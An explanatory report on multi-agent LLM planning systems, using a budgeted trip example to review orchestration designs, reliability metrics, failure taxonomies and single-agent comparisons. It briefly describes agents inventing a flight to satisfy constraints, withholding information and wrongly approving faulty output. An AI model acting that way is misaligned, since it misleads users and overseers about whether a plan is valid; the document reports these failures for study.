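# Orchestrator-and-specialist LLM systems for planning, and whether re-planning makes them more reliable

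## What are these systems, and what would make one reliable?

An orchestrator-and-specialist system is software in which several AI agents work on one task under the direction of a central agent. Each agent runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. When developers use such a system for planning, the user states a goal, such as a holiday, and the central agent splits it into parts. Agents with narrower roles work on the parts, and the user receives a single plan. Many developers instruct the central agent to change the plan when something goes wrong, and they argue that this makes the system more robust than a fixed sequence of steps. Whether they are right depends partly on what "robust" and "reliable" mean, and people use both words loosely.

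A language model on its own can only produce text. To look up a flight, it needs a tool, meaning a function such as a database search that the surrounding software runs for it. Weber (2026) explains in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that the model outputs a call with parameters, the software executes the call, and the result can go into the model's next prompt. From here on, "agent" means a language model that runs in such a loop, calling tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Weber defines the term more loosely, as any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools.

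### Five designs and one small trip

Suppose a vegetarian is planning a three-day trip on a budget of $900. The first flight found costs $420, the hotel $300, and meals at the only vegetarian restaurant $200, for a total of $920, which is $20 over budget. Another flight, at $380, would bring the total down to $880. These prices are illustrative, but Ou, Vaduguru and Fried (2025) use a similar conflict to motivate their travel-planning system in *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning*.

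In a fixed workflow, a programmer writes the steps and their order in advance: flight, then hotel, then restaurant, then a step that compiles the plan. The flight step ends before any dinner price is known and never runs again, so the workflow outputs a $920 trip. A programmer could add a branch that searches for flights again whenever the total exceeds the budget, and Weber's definition of a workflow allows such branches. But the programmer would have to foresee each conflict, and the next trip may need a different hotel rather than a different flight.

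An orchestrator is a central agent that splits the goal, chooses which specialist acts next and decides when the work is complete. A specialist is an agent with a narrow role and its own tools, such as flight search, that acts only when the orchestrator calls it. This arrangement allows the system to go back and reconsider the flight, but doesn't guarantee that it will. According to *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator typically plans first, drawing up a graph of sub-tasks with arrows showing which ones need results from others, and the system then executes that graph. An orchestrator that works this way and never revisits its plan delivers the same $920 trip as the fixed workflow.

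Re-planning would rescue the trip. It means changing the plan, during or after a run, because a check, an error or new information shows that the plan fails. The system can repair the plan by swapping the flight and keeping the rest, or replace it fully by throwing out the hotel and the restaurant as well and starting over. Weber uses "orchestrator-worker" for a manager that splits and delegates the work, and "planner-executor" for one that also takes feedback from the workers and revises the plan until the result is right. In practice the two categories overlap. For example, Weber classifies Anthropic's research system as planner-executor, although its developers call it orchestrator-worker.

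Some multi-agent systems have no orchestrator. In a handoff system, each agent decides which agent takes over next. The restaurant agent would be the last to add a price, so the trip plan would be right only if that agent happened to sum the costs and pass the work back to the flight agent.

A single agent that holds all the tools could also return to the flight search, so this flexibility is not unique to teams. Ou and colleagues argue for dividing the work on other grounds. A lone agent has to reason over an ever longer record of search results and pick correctly from a large set of tools, and its early errors carry through the rest of a long task. Claims about splitting the work therefore need separate evidence from claims about going back over it.

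### Where the pattern came from, and how common it is

*HuggingGPT* (March 2023) had most of the pattern, though its specialists were AI models for particular jobs rather than agents with their own tools. ChatGPT planned the tasks, picked a model for each from the online library Hugging Face by reading the models' descriptions, ran the models, and summarised the results. *AutoGen* (August 2023) introduced a framework for building applications out of conversations among agents, and Ou and colleagues built their travel planner on it two years later.

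It is hard to tell how common these systems are in 2026, because the surveys measure other things. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but that figure covers agents of every design. Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 conference talks by practitioners in *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* and found role specialisation and coordination by a supervisor among the recurring strategies, but gave no percentages. Weber found that the coding agents of four major providers all delegate work to subagents from a central loop. This is probably the most widely used form of the pattern, though Weber's sample of 22 systems can't show how common it is.

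Some evidence, however, favors fixed workflows. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with the teams behind 20 systems in production or pilot use. Sixteen of the systems ran on structured workflows whose sequence of tasks people had defined beforehand, and only one allowed unconstrained exploration, in a sandbox. The teams deliberately gave up autonomy for control. The interviews took place between April and November 2025, so the balance may have shifted since. Still, they make the fixed workflow a serious competitor, because working engineers chose it knowing the alternative. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024) likewise recommends workflows for predictability on well-defined tasks and agents for tasks whose steps nobody can specify in advance.

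### TravelPlanner

Ou and colleagues tested their system on *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark (a set of tasks with automatic scoring) based on trips much like the one above. It contains 1,225 requests, 1,000 of them reserved for testing. Trips last three, five or seven days and cover one, two or three cities. The agent has six search tools, for cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation, and a notebook for recording what it finds. The tools use a fixed database of about four million entries, so every system works with the same prices. In an easier mode, the agent receives the necessary information at the start and only has to plan.

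A valid plan meets two sorts of constraint. The user states some of them, and these come in five types: a budget, house rules such as allowing pets, a type of room, a cuisine, and a transport preference such as no flights. The easiest requests carry only a budget, the hardest carry three user-stated constraints. Eight more are matters of common sense that no user would spell out:

- everything in the plan exists in the database
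- no key information is missing
- each day's activities lie in that day's city or cities
- the route between cities is reasonable
- no restaurant appears twice
- no attraction appears twice
- the means of transport do not conflict, as flying and driving one's own car would
- each stay meets the accommodation's minimum number of nights

Twenty graduate students wrote plans for the requests, so that each request has at least one valid answer. Xie and colleagues then reset every budget based on what the human plan cost, because too many plans would have met a generous budget. The budgets therefore leave little slack, and small overruns like the $20 above matter.

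For scoring, a language model converts the written plan into a structured form, which scripts then check. The delivery rate is the share of tasks for which the system produces any plan within 30 steps. The final pass rate is the share for which the plan meets every constraint. Xie and colleagues also compute two other rates separately for commonsense and user-stated constraints. The micro pass rate is the fraction of constraints met, pooled across all plans. The macro pass rate is the fraction of plans that meet every constraint of that type.

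The micro rate can be high while hardly any plan is valid. A plan that meets nine of ten constraints and breaks only the budget scores 90% on single constraints but does not count toward the final pass rate. If a system met each of the ten with a probability of 0.9, independently, all ten would hold in about 35% of plans (0.9 to the tenth power). The share of valid plans also can't exceed the share that meet the constraint broken most often. GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model working in the easier mode, met about 81% of the commonsense constraints, yet only 15% of its plans met all eight. The main reason was the minimum-stay rule, which only about a third of the plans satisfied.

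Real constraints also affect one another. Switching to a cheaper hotel may bring a trip within budget but violate that hotel's minimum-stay rule. A system can therefore keep revising a plan, fixing one problem each time, without ever reaching a valid one. This interaction also makes the final pass rate the better measure of whether a plan is usable, because a plan that meets most of its constraints but exceeds the traveller's budget is still unusable.

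### Four meanings of reliability

In a survey by Pan and colleagues, practitioners put core technical performance, which includes reliability, far ahead of governance or compliance as a development priority. But a system can be reliable in one sense and not in another, and re-planning may improve one kind of reliability while worsening another.

In the simplest sense, a system is reliable if it produces a valid plan on average. The final pass rate measures this, usually from one run per task. It doesn't show whether the system would succeed again if given the same request.

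*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k, which is the chance that a system succeeds on the same task in all of k separate runs, averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues estimate it by running each task n times and computing the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming, where tests can pick out the good attempt, but it rises with k while pass^k falls. If each independent run has a 0.9 chance of success, the chance that all eight of eight runs succeed is 0.9^8, or 0.43, while the chance that at least one succeeds is practically 1.

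Two systems that both average 90% can differ greatly in reliability. One might always solve the same nine trips out of ten and never the tenth, which gives a pass^8 of 0.90. Another might have a 0.9 chance on every trip, which gives 0.43. Users of the first can learn which trips not to give it, but the second could fail on any trip. Real systems fall somewhere between. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on retail tasks, it succeeded on about 61% of them in a single run and on about 25% in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 2%, so it must have handled some tasks quite dependably and failed often on others.

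More capable models still have this problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. The paper's score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs on a task. It equals 1 whether the agent always solves a task or always fails it, so it means little without the accuracy. Across runs, the agents chose similar kinds of action but in varying order, which is directly relevant to planning. They worked in simple loops without an orchestrator, so these results do not show whether adding one would make them more consistent. Re-planning might help by catching runs that began badly, or it might add another decision that varies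 between runs.

Recovery from faults is a separate matter. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by making tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2. They divide the success rate with faults by the normal success rate and cap the ratio at 1. Most models scored close to 1. But a system that solves a tenth of its tasks with or without faults would also score 1, and the injected faults produced obvious signs, such as error messages. The $920 trip produces no such sign, because every search returns a true price and the only fault is in the total. An agent that is good at retrying a dead connection may still deliver that plan.

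Lastly, a reliable system should decline when no valid plan exists. If the cheapest flight cost $410, the trip would come to $910, and the right answer would be that it cannot be done for $900. TravelPlanner gives no credit for that answer, since every request in it has a solution, and a refusal lowers the delivery rate. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) presents a newer benchmark, TravelBench, with "Unsolvable" tasks that test whether agents recognise the limits of what they can do, which may cover more than impossible budgets. An instruction to re-plan can do harm when no valid plan exists. An orchestrator told to revise until every constraint holds will keep searching for a flight that does not exist until it runs out of steps or puts an invented one in the plan, unless its developers have also told it when to stop.

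## How does an orchestrator divide a goal, assign the parts and combine the results?

An orchestrator repeats a short loop. It reads the goal, writes sub-tasks, picks a specialist for one of them, sends an instruction, reads the specialist's report, and then continues, changes the plan or stops. Nearly everything that passes between the agents is ordinary text written by one language model and read by another, so a vague sentence can ruin a travel plan just as a software bug can.

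### The control loop

Published systems differ in their details, but most run some version of this:

```text
record = goal and constraints, no facts yet
plan   = split(goal)      # sub-tasks, and what each needs from the others

repeat until the step limit:
    task       = a sub-task whose inputs are already in the record
    specialist = match(task, descriptions of the specialists)
    report     = specialist(instruction for the task, selected facts)
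    add report to record

    if the report shows a failure, or progress has stalled:
        plan = re-plan(record), or stop
    if no sub-task is left:
        draft = combine(record)
        if draft meets every constraint: return draft
        plan = re-plan(record, broken constraint), or stop

return the best draft, or tell the user that no valid plan turned up
```

Some sub-tasks depend on others. For example, an agent can't search for a hotel until the city has been chosen. The record that serves as the system's working memory is the conversation so far in some systems and a structured file in others.

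The orchestrator usually matches a sub-task to a specialist by reading a short written description of each one, so it doesn't need a list of all their tools. *AgentOrchestra* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a central planner with five specialists. Each specialist has its own small set of tools, which keeps the planner's list of choices short. One of the five, a reporter, combines the others' findings into a single document and removes duplicate references.

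### The trip, message by message

Here is the $900 trip again, with the same illustrative prices, as it passes through the loop.

1. The user asks for three days away, with vegetarian food, for $900 in all.
2. The orchestrator writes four sub-tasks: find a return flight, find a hotel, find restaurants, and add up the cost. The searches need only the city and the dates. The sum needs all three prices.
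3. The orchestrator sends the flight specialist the cities and dates and asks for a return flight. The specialist's search returns several, and it reports one at $420.
4. The orchestrator asks the hotel specialist for a room on those nights. The report gives a price of $300, so the record stands at $720.
5. The orchestrator asks the restaurant specialist for vegetarian meals. The report gives $200, at the only vegetarian restaurant in the city. The record stands at $920.
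6. No search remains, so the orchestrator adds up the prices and finds the draft $20 over budget. It re-plans. The restaurant has no substitute, so it keeps the meals and the hotel and reopens the flight.
7. The orchestrator asks the flight specialist for a return flight on the same dates at no more than $400. The report gives one at $380.
8. The total is now $880. The orchestrator checks the other constraints again, since the new flight might land after the restaurant closes, and sends the user the plan.

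The first flight instruction left out price, so the specialist had no reason to prefer the $380 flight. The second added only a price ceiling, which the orchestrator computed by subtracting the other costs from the budget. If the orchestrator had just asked for something cheaper, a $410 flight would have satisfied the request and left the trip $10 over budget. Step 7 also depends on step 5, where the restaurant specialist reported $200 and added that there was no alternative. Without that remark, the orchestrator might have used its next call to search for cheaper meals.

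The orchestrator could have avoided the detour by splitting the budget into $400, $300 and $200 at the start, but it doesn't have the prices at that point. With an even split of $300 each, the flight specialist would report that no affordable flight exists, even though the trip is possible within the $900 total. The budget links sub-tasks that are otherwise mostly independent, so the orchestrator must either set the shares without prices or check the total afterwards and revise the plan if the total is too high.

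### A full plan or one step at a time

In step 2, the orchestrator wrote its whole plan before calling anyone. Some systems always work this way. In *COLLATOR* (2026), the orchestrator writes a complete specification of the team as a graph, and the agents then run in the order that the arrows dictate. Slightly simplified, the output of agent v is

o(v) = f(x, s(v), {o(u) : u → v})

where x is the task, s(v) stands for the agent's own settings, and the braces contain the outputs of the agents on which v depends.

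A full graph lets the flight, hotel and restaurant searches run at the same time, since no arrow joins them, and lets a programmer inspect the plan before any of it runs. But an orchestrator that produces a full graph is harder to train. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) treats the entire orchestration as one action and rewards it with 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, so the reward doesn't show which part of the graph caused a failure. *COLLATOR* addresses this by changing a single field of the specification and attributing the difference in reward to that field.

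The alternative is to choose one call at a time and read its result before choosing the next. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) models this as a Markov decision process, a standard framework for sequential choices. The state is the task plus the history so far, and each choice leads to a new state. In the trip example, the orchestrator could work out after the hotel report that $180 remained and include that figure in its instruction to the restaurant specialist. This would reveal the conflict one step sooner. But the searches would then run one after another, and the orchestrator would still choose a $420 flight before it had any information about dinner.

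Other systems fall in between. In *E³-Orch* (2026), the orchestrator proposes milestones, draws dependency graphs for reaching them, delegates the work and re-plans from the results. *MAS-Loop* (2026) keeps the full graph, but after the team finishes, a second model, the refiner, reads the record of the run and edits the team. The refiner can add an agent, rewrite a role, switch a tool or allow more rounds of search. This is also re-planning, though it changes who does the work and how, rather than the itinerary.

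### Magentic-One and Surfer 2

Microsoft's *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) ran on models that are now old, but it shows clearly how an orchestrator can combine a full plan with step-by-step choices. Its orchestrator has four specialists: one browses the web, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it. An outer loop maintains a task ledger, which lists verified facts, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses. Listing the guesses separately lets the agents use what the model remembers without treating it as established. The ledger also holds a plan in plain language, which serves as a hint that the agents needn't follow exactly.

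At every step of the inner loop, the orchestrator answers five questions, and the answers make up a second ledger, for progress:

- Has the team completed the request?
- Is it going round in circles?
- Is it getting anywhere?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

A counter goes up whenever the answers indicate a loop or a lack of progress. In the experiments, once the counter exceeded 2, the orchestrator left the inner loop, noted what had probably gone wrong and what it had learned, revised the ledger and the plan, and started again. All the agents clear their memories at that point, so the specialists lose whatever the ledger doesn't contain.

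Planning the $920 trip never stalls, so the counter, which responds to stalling, doesn't catch the error. The model could catch it only when answering the first question, and only if it added up the costs.

To test the design, Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose the next agent. Performance fell by 31% on the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file reading and calculation. The simpler version lacked the ledgers, the plan, the loop detection and the explicit instructions, so the result supports using them together but doesn't show how much re-planning contributed. The counter also missed some loops. When Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o label the problems in their logs, the most common was agents repeating unproductive actions without changing strategy, followed by insufficient verification.

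In *Surfer 2*, Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the company H that operates computers by looking at screenshots and uses a separate model, the validator, to judge success. The orchestrator can only create a plan, delegate a sub-task, re-plan or answer the user. A navigator does the clicking and typing. When the navigator proposes an answer, the validator checks it against the task, the history of actions and the latest screenshots. The orchestrator receives the verdict and the navigator's own report, then decides whether to accept the result, refine it or re-plan. Andreux and colleagues report that validation stops 15–20% of errors from spreading, which implies that most still spread.

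Andreux and colleagues also leave the orchestrator out where it doesn't help. For simple tasks, the navigator takes the request directly. The system ran without an orchestrator on two benchmarks, which cover desktop and phone tasks, and scored 60.1% and 87.1%. It used an orchestrator on the other two, which cover web tasks, and scored 97.1% and 69.6%. The tasks differ too much to compare these scores, but the team chose the configurations through ablation studies (tests that remove one component at a time).

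### POrchestra: specialists that ask for new instructions

In many systems, the orchestrator can change a specialist's instructions only after the specialist has finished. If the specialist discovers halfway through that it lacks the right tool, it can only carry on or report failure. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes POrchestra, a system that lets specialists ask for changes while they work. Each specialist starts with a sub-goal, background information, a set of tools and a step budget. It can pause at any point to send the orchestrator its status, a request, and the tool output that supports the request. The orchestrator can then change any of the four starting conditions, and the same specialist resumes with its memory intact.

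One task asked for Greenland's 2020 population as given on Wikipedia on 1 January 2021. The specialist had a search tool and a page reader but could not find the old version of the page with either, so it requested access to past revisions. The orchestrator added a tool for running code and an example of how to query Wikipedia's revision history, and the specialist's next action returned the right figure, 56,081. However, permission to interrupt helps only once the specialist detects that it is stuck, and here it made 26 tool calls, mostly repeated searches, before sending the request.

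Feng and colleagues give a simple argument for why waiting is harmful. If a specialist runs for H steps, a problem arises at a random moment, and the orchestrator can step in only at the end, the average delay is H/2 and the chance that help arrives within d steps is d/H. With POrchestra's default budget of 30 steps, the average delay would be 15 steps, and the chance of help within three steps would be 10%. This assumes that the specialist always uses its full budget, so it overstates the delay for specialists that give up early.

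POrchestra and seven rival systems were compared by their success rates on GAIA, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Verified. In GAIA2, agents handle email, calendars and shopping while new messages arrive and requirements change. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs. Gemini-3-Flash was the orchestrator, and three models took turns as the specialists. Each cell below gives POrchestra's success rate in per cent, then the best rival's.

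| Specialists' model | GAIA (165 tasks) | GAIA2 (128 tasks) | SWE-Bench Verified (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.5 vs 63.6 | 47.7 vs 39.8 | 71 vs 70 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 78.2 vs 76.4 | 53.9 vs 46.9 | 77 vs 76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.6 vs 75.2 | 55.5 vs 44.5 | 79 vs 78 |

The relative gains in the nine cells average 9.1%, the paper's headline figure, or about 4.6 percentage points. On SWE-Bench, POrchestra fixed one more bug per hundred than its best rival in each comparison, while on GAIA2 it led by 7 to 11 points. With 128 tasks, the margin of error on a single score is almost 9 points either way, and Feng and colleagues report no repeated runs for this comparison, so a single cell is weak evidence. But POrchestra came first in all nine, and its lead was generally largest where conditions change during the task, as one would expect if the mid-run requests were responsible.

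Systems that fixed their plan in advance did badly on GAIA2. AutoAgents, whose roles and workflow Feng and colleagues fixed at the start, completed none of the tasks that test adaptability, with any of the three models. POrchestra completed between 31% and 47% of them.

Feng and colleagues came closer to isolating the mechanism by taking tools away from specialists at random moments and varying what would bring in the orchestrator. When the specialists could ask for help, the system recovered in 92% of cases, with a mean delay of 1.67 steps. When the orchestrator checked on them every 5, 10 or 20 steps, more frequent checks worked better but cost more, and on complete GAIA2 tasks the frequent interruptions could lower overall success. A system that called in the orchestrator only at the end of a sub-task or after an error tended to miss problems that produced no error message.

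None of this would keep the $920 trip within budget unless the orchestrator had divided that budget among the specialists. A specialist can report a problem in its own sub-task, but only an agent that sees all the prices can notice that the total is too high.

The specialists' requests also serve as training data. A request for a missing tool identifies the instruction that should have included it, while a final score shows only whether the whole run succeeded. Feng and colleagues first train a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate Gemini-3-Flash's orchestration decisions. The trained orchestrator then runs tasks and collects requests. For each request, the original Qwen model judges whether the orchestrator could have avoided the problem with the information it had at the time. If so, Qwen writes a short hint, for example to include a particular tool. Qwen writes no hint if the user simply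 changed the requirements.

In the last stage, a teacher and a student start as copies of the same orchestrator, but only the teacher sees the hint. The student writes a decision, both models assign probabilities to every piece of text in it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In this way the student learns to decide as though it had read the hint. The quantity that training minimises is

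L = L(outcome) + λ · L(hint)

where the outcome term makes decisions from successful runs more likely, the hint term is the gap between student and teacher (a KL divergence), and λ sets the balance between them.

The small orchestrator scored 67.5% on GAIA before training, 72.4% after imitation and 77.9% after the last stage. On GAIA2 it went from 29.7% to 43.8% and then 49.2%. The last stage therefore added about 5.5 points on each benchmark. The hints account for only part of this gain, since the GAIA2 score without them was still 46.1%, about four tasks fewer out of 128. The weight on the hints, λ, also matters. The worst of the three non-zero values that Feng and colleagues tried gave 44.5%, which is lower than the score without hints.

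### What gets lost between agents

Dividing the work gives each agent less to read, but it also leaves each agent without some of the information. In another POrchestra run, the system had to find the postal code with the lowest property crime rate. The orchestrator already had the rates for 18 codes when it asked a specialist to look up the remaining 12 and pick the lowest of all 30. It told the specialist that many rates were known but left out the numbers. The specialist found a minimum of 12.17 among its own 12, noticed that it couldn't make the full comparison, and asked for the other rates. The true minimum, 3.44, was among those 18. A specialist that couldn't ask might well have reported 12.17, with no sign of the error in its report.

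A specialist can also fail to pass information up to the orchestrator. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a specialist for phone tasks learned what kind of user name a login required. It didn't tell the supervising agent, which didn't ask, and the login kept failing.

In the travel planner of Ou and colleagues, the rules on who may see what are explicit:

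- Every agent sees the user's request and the public conversation.
- Each specialist also sees the full results of its own searches, but not those of other specialists.
- All search results go automatically into a shared notebook.
- The agent that compiles the itinerary reads the notebook, while the orchestrator and the specialists do not.

Suppose the flight specialist finds both flights but mentions only the $420 one in the conversation. The $380 flight is in the notebook, where the compiler can find it. The orchestrator, which decides which specialist to call next, can't read the notebook, so it may send the flight specialist to repeat the search.

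Ou and colleagues tested the notebook on TravelPlanner with GPT-4o, without an orchestrator. Agents for transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions spoke in that fixed order, and then a compiler assembled the plan. Without the notebook, the compiler had to rely on the conversation, and 17.5% of the plans contained at least one item, such as a hotel or a flight number, that did not exist in the database. The notebook reduced such inventions and removed more than half of the flight-number errors. The final pass rate rose from 1.25% to 5%, and the plans met 39.8% of individual user-stated constraints, up from 12.9%.

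The percentages fit a sample of 80 trips, which would mean one valid plan without the notebook and four with it. A difference of three plans could easily be luck. The threefold rise in constraints met is based on many more observations, so it is better evidence that the notebook helped. The notebook probably helped because it copies details automatically, so no specialist has to judge which ones others will need later. The drawback is that the compiler has more to read.

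Surfer 2 keeps the browser session open from one sub-task to the next, so the navigator can begin where it left off. Andreux and colleagues report that keeping context in this way cuts the number of navigation steps by 30–40%.

### Where the loop goes wrong

Every step of the loop can fail. A bad split, such as the even division of the budget, makes even good work by the specialists useless. When matching, the orchestrator may choose a specialist without the tools for the job or, as in one POrchestra run, equip it badly. In that run, the orchestrator had information that a web page no longer existed, yet it sent a specialist with only a search tool and a page reader to recover the page's date from archives. The specialist requested direct access to a web archive, but the run timed out.

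Sometimes the choice of agents fails because the model's output is in the wrong format. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework in which a model has to recruit a set number of agents and list them in a required format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, formatting errors caused 57% of the failures on a set of mathematics problems. More capable models presumably make fewer of these errors.

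The wording of instructions also matters. Andreux and colleagues found that minor changes in prompt wording changed accuracy by 5–10%. An instruction can also be specific but wrong. When one POrchestra specialist asked for help locating a website, the orchestrator guessed an address. The specialist searched it and found a company that wrote essays for customers, and this run timed out too.

Misreading the evidence often leads to stopping too early. One GAIA2 task required the system to book a cab only if a guest confirmed within three minutes of receiving an email. AOrchestra, a rival system that adjusts its plan only between specialists, had one specialist wait 180 seconds and conclude that no confirmation had come. A second specialist checked the inbox and agreed. The benchmark's checker failed the run, partly because of the missing cab. In POrchestra's run, the specialist also concluded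 that the time was up, but it asked the orchestrator before stopping. A new email had just arrived, and it was the confirmation. Failures like AOrchestra's are hard to spot from outside, since *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs often finish without any error message.

Cemri and colleagues made the best-known count of such failures. They first read about 150 logs closely and drew the failure categories from what they saw. Several annotators then labelled the same logs independently and refined the definitions until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Finally, a language model, whose labels agreed with the human ones at a kappa of 0.77, classified 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One. The tasks were mainly programming, mathematics and general assistance. The resulting taxonomy has 14 failure modes, which the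 examples in the table apply to the trip.

| Failure mode | Share of failures | On the trip |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | **44.2%** | |
| Disobeys the task | 11.8% | The plan ignores the vegetarian request |
| Disobeys its role | 1.5% | The hotel specialist rewrites the flights |
| Repeats steps | 15.7% | The same flight search runs over and over |
| Loses the conversation history | 2.8% | The hotel's price drops out of the record |
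| Misses the conditions for stopping | 12.4% | Searches continue after the total reaches $880 |
| **Misalignment between agents** | **32.3%** | |
| Resets the conversation | 2.2% | Planning restarts from nothing |
| Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | The flight specialist guesses the departure city |
| Drifts off the task | 7.4% | The specialists write a guide to the city |
| Withholds information | 0.85% | The restaurant report omits that there is no alternative |
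| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | The orchestrator overlooks the $380 flight |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | The orchestrator concludes that the flight must change, then calls the hotel specialist |
| **Verification** | **23.5%** | |
| Stops too early | 6.2% | The user gets a plan without meals |
| Checks nothing, or only part | 8.2% | No agent adds up the prices |
| Checks wrongly | 9.1% | The orchestrator adds up the prices and gets $890 |

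Repetition is the most common failure, as it was in Magentic-One's own logs. Dividing the goal and choosing specialists are among an orchestrator's main decisions, but none of the 14 modes covers doing either badly. Someone reading a log mostly sees the consequences, such as a specialist that drifts or repeats itself, and would probably label those. Withheld information may similarly be more common than 0.85%, because a reader can detect an omission only if another line in the log shows that the agent had the information. The automatic labels add some uncertainty too, since different models in *MAESTRO* disagreed about why the same runs had failed.

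Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix some of the faults. In ChatDev, a system of agents that imitates a software company, clearer role descriptions raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points with the same underlying model. At least some of these failures therefore come from the team's setup, and developers can reduce them without a better model.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to newer models and found that wrong checks separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode. With Gemini-3-Flash, the agent wrongly approved faulty output in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Part of the gap between failed and successful runs is to be expected, because an agent that catches its mistake has a chance to correct it and succeed. The 50% is more worrying, because if a model approves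 faulty output in half of its successful runs, its approval is weak evidence that a plan is valid.

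## Does dividing the work among agents beat a single agent?

Dividing the work among agents does not beat a single agent in general. In a comparison that covered 260 set-ups, teams led by an orchestrator did about as well on average as single agents but took almost four times as many steps. The results varied widely by benchmark, with the orchestrated teams scoring nearly twice as high as single agents on one and half as high on another.

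Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran that comparison because earlier ones had given teams and single agents different prompts, tools or amounts of computation. They kept the prompts and tools the same, aimed to match the computation, and varied how the agents were organised. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, worked in five designs:

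- a single agent
- three independent agents, whose answers a final step pastes together without comparing them
- an orchestrator that directs three subagents for up to five rounds
- three peers that debate for three rounds, with no orchestrator
- a hybrid, in which the subagents have an orchestrator but can also message each other

Four of the benchmarks used all nine models. Anthropic withdrew one model before Kim and colleagues added the last two benchmarks, so the total is 260 rather than 270. The table gives success rates averaged over the models.

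| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | With an orchestrator | Best of the five designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 50 | 34.9% | 63.1% | Orchestrator, 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 100 | 31.8% | 31.9% | Peers, 34.7% |
| WorkBench (email, calendars, customer records) | 100 | 62.9% | 62.1% | Peers, 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 20 | 52.2% | 50.6% | Single agent, 52.2% |
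| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 20 | 34.4% | 27.8% | Independent agents, 35.0% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 100 | 56.8% | 28.2% | Single agent, 56.8% |

Across the six rows, single agents average 45.5% and systems with an orchestrator average 44.0%. Only the first and last rows show a difference too large to be explained by chance. On the two 20-task benchmarks, the margin of error for a single model is about ±20 percentage points.

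The agents in a team differed only in their role prompts, so the experiment tests whether dividing the work helps. It does not test one of the main arguments for orchestrator-and-specialist systems, which is that it helps to give each specialist its own small set of tools.

### Why teams gained on finance and lost on crafting

Kim and colleagues looked for the reason in the execution traces. On Finance Agent, a single agent worked through its sources one after another. In one trace about a merger, it searched the news, then company filings, and spent its remaining turns on a search that was still too narrow. In the orchestrated team, one agent covered regulation and news, a second covered filings, and a third covered the effect on operations. None of them needed the others' results to begin, and the orchestrator combined what they found.

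On PlanCraft, a single agent could make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid, and crafting the wall. The team split this into three jobs. One agent researched the recipe, although looking it up takes a single step, and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and their messages to each other used up tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that they could have used to reason about the grid.

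Kim and colleagues scored the complexity of each benchmark from 0 to 1, and the two scores were almost equal, at 0.41 for Finance Agent and 0.42 for PlanCraft. Greater complexity therefore doesn't seem to explain the PlanCraft result. Their explanation is that finance questions split into parts that agents can work on separately, while crafting steps depend on each other. The traces fit this, but there is no separate measure of how well each task splits, so the explanation remains an interpretation of two benchmarks.

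### Is crafting a wall like planning a trip?

Kim and colleagues derive from these results a rule of thumb that planning tasks favour a single agent. PlanCraft is a narrow basis for that rule. Its recipes can be very short, and all the agents see the same inventory, so specialists have little to find out. Planning a trip takes a lot of research, and most of the searches can run separately, much like the research in Finance Agent. Trip planning resembles PlanCraft later, when the agents have to fit the results together.

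On WorkBench, which the paper also classes as planning, the orchestrator made almost no difference (62.1% against 62.9%). So the heavy loss on PlanCraft seems to come from splitting short chains of dependent steps rather than from planning itself.

A system could also divide the searching among agents and have one agent assemble the plan. Ou and colleagues built a travel planner this way and compared it with a single agent on real trip requests. None of Kim and colleagues' six benchmarks requires a plan in which separately chosen items share a budget.

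### What coordination costs

A single agent averaged 7.2 reasoning turns per task, and an orchestrated team averaged 27.7. The extra 20.5 turns, which the paper calls "overhead", are 285% of the single agent's total. The hybrid design's overhead was 515%. A curve fitted to the averages predicts about 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten, because each extra agent adds messages for the others to read.

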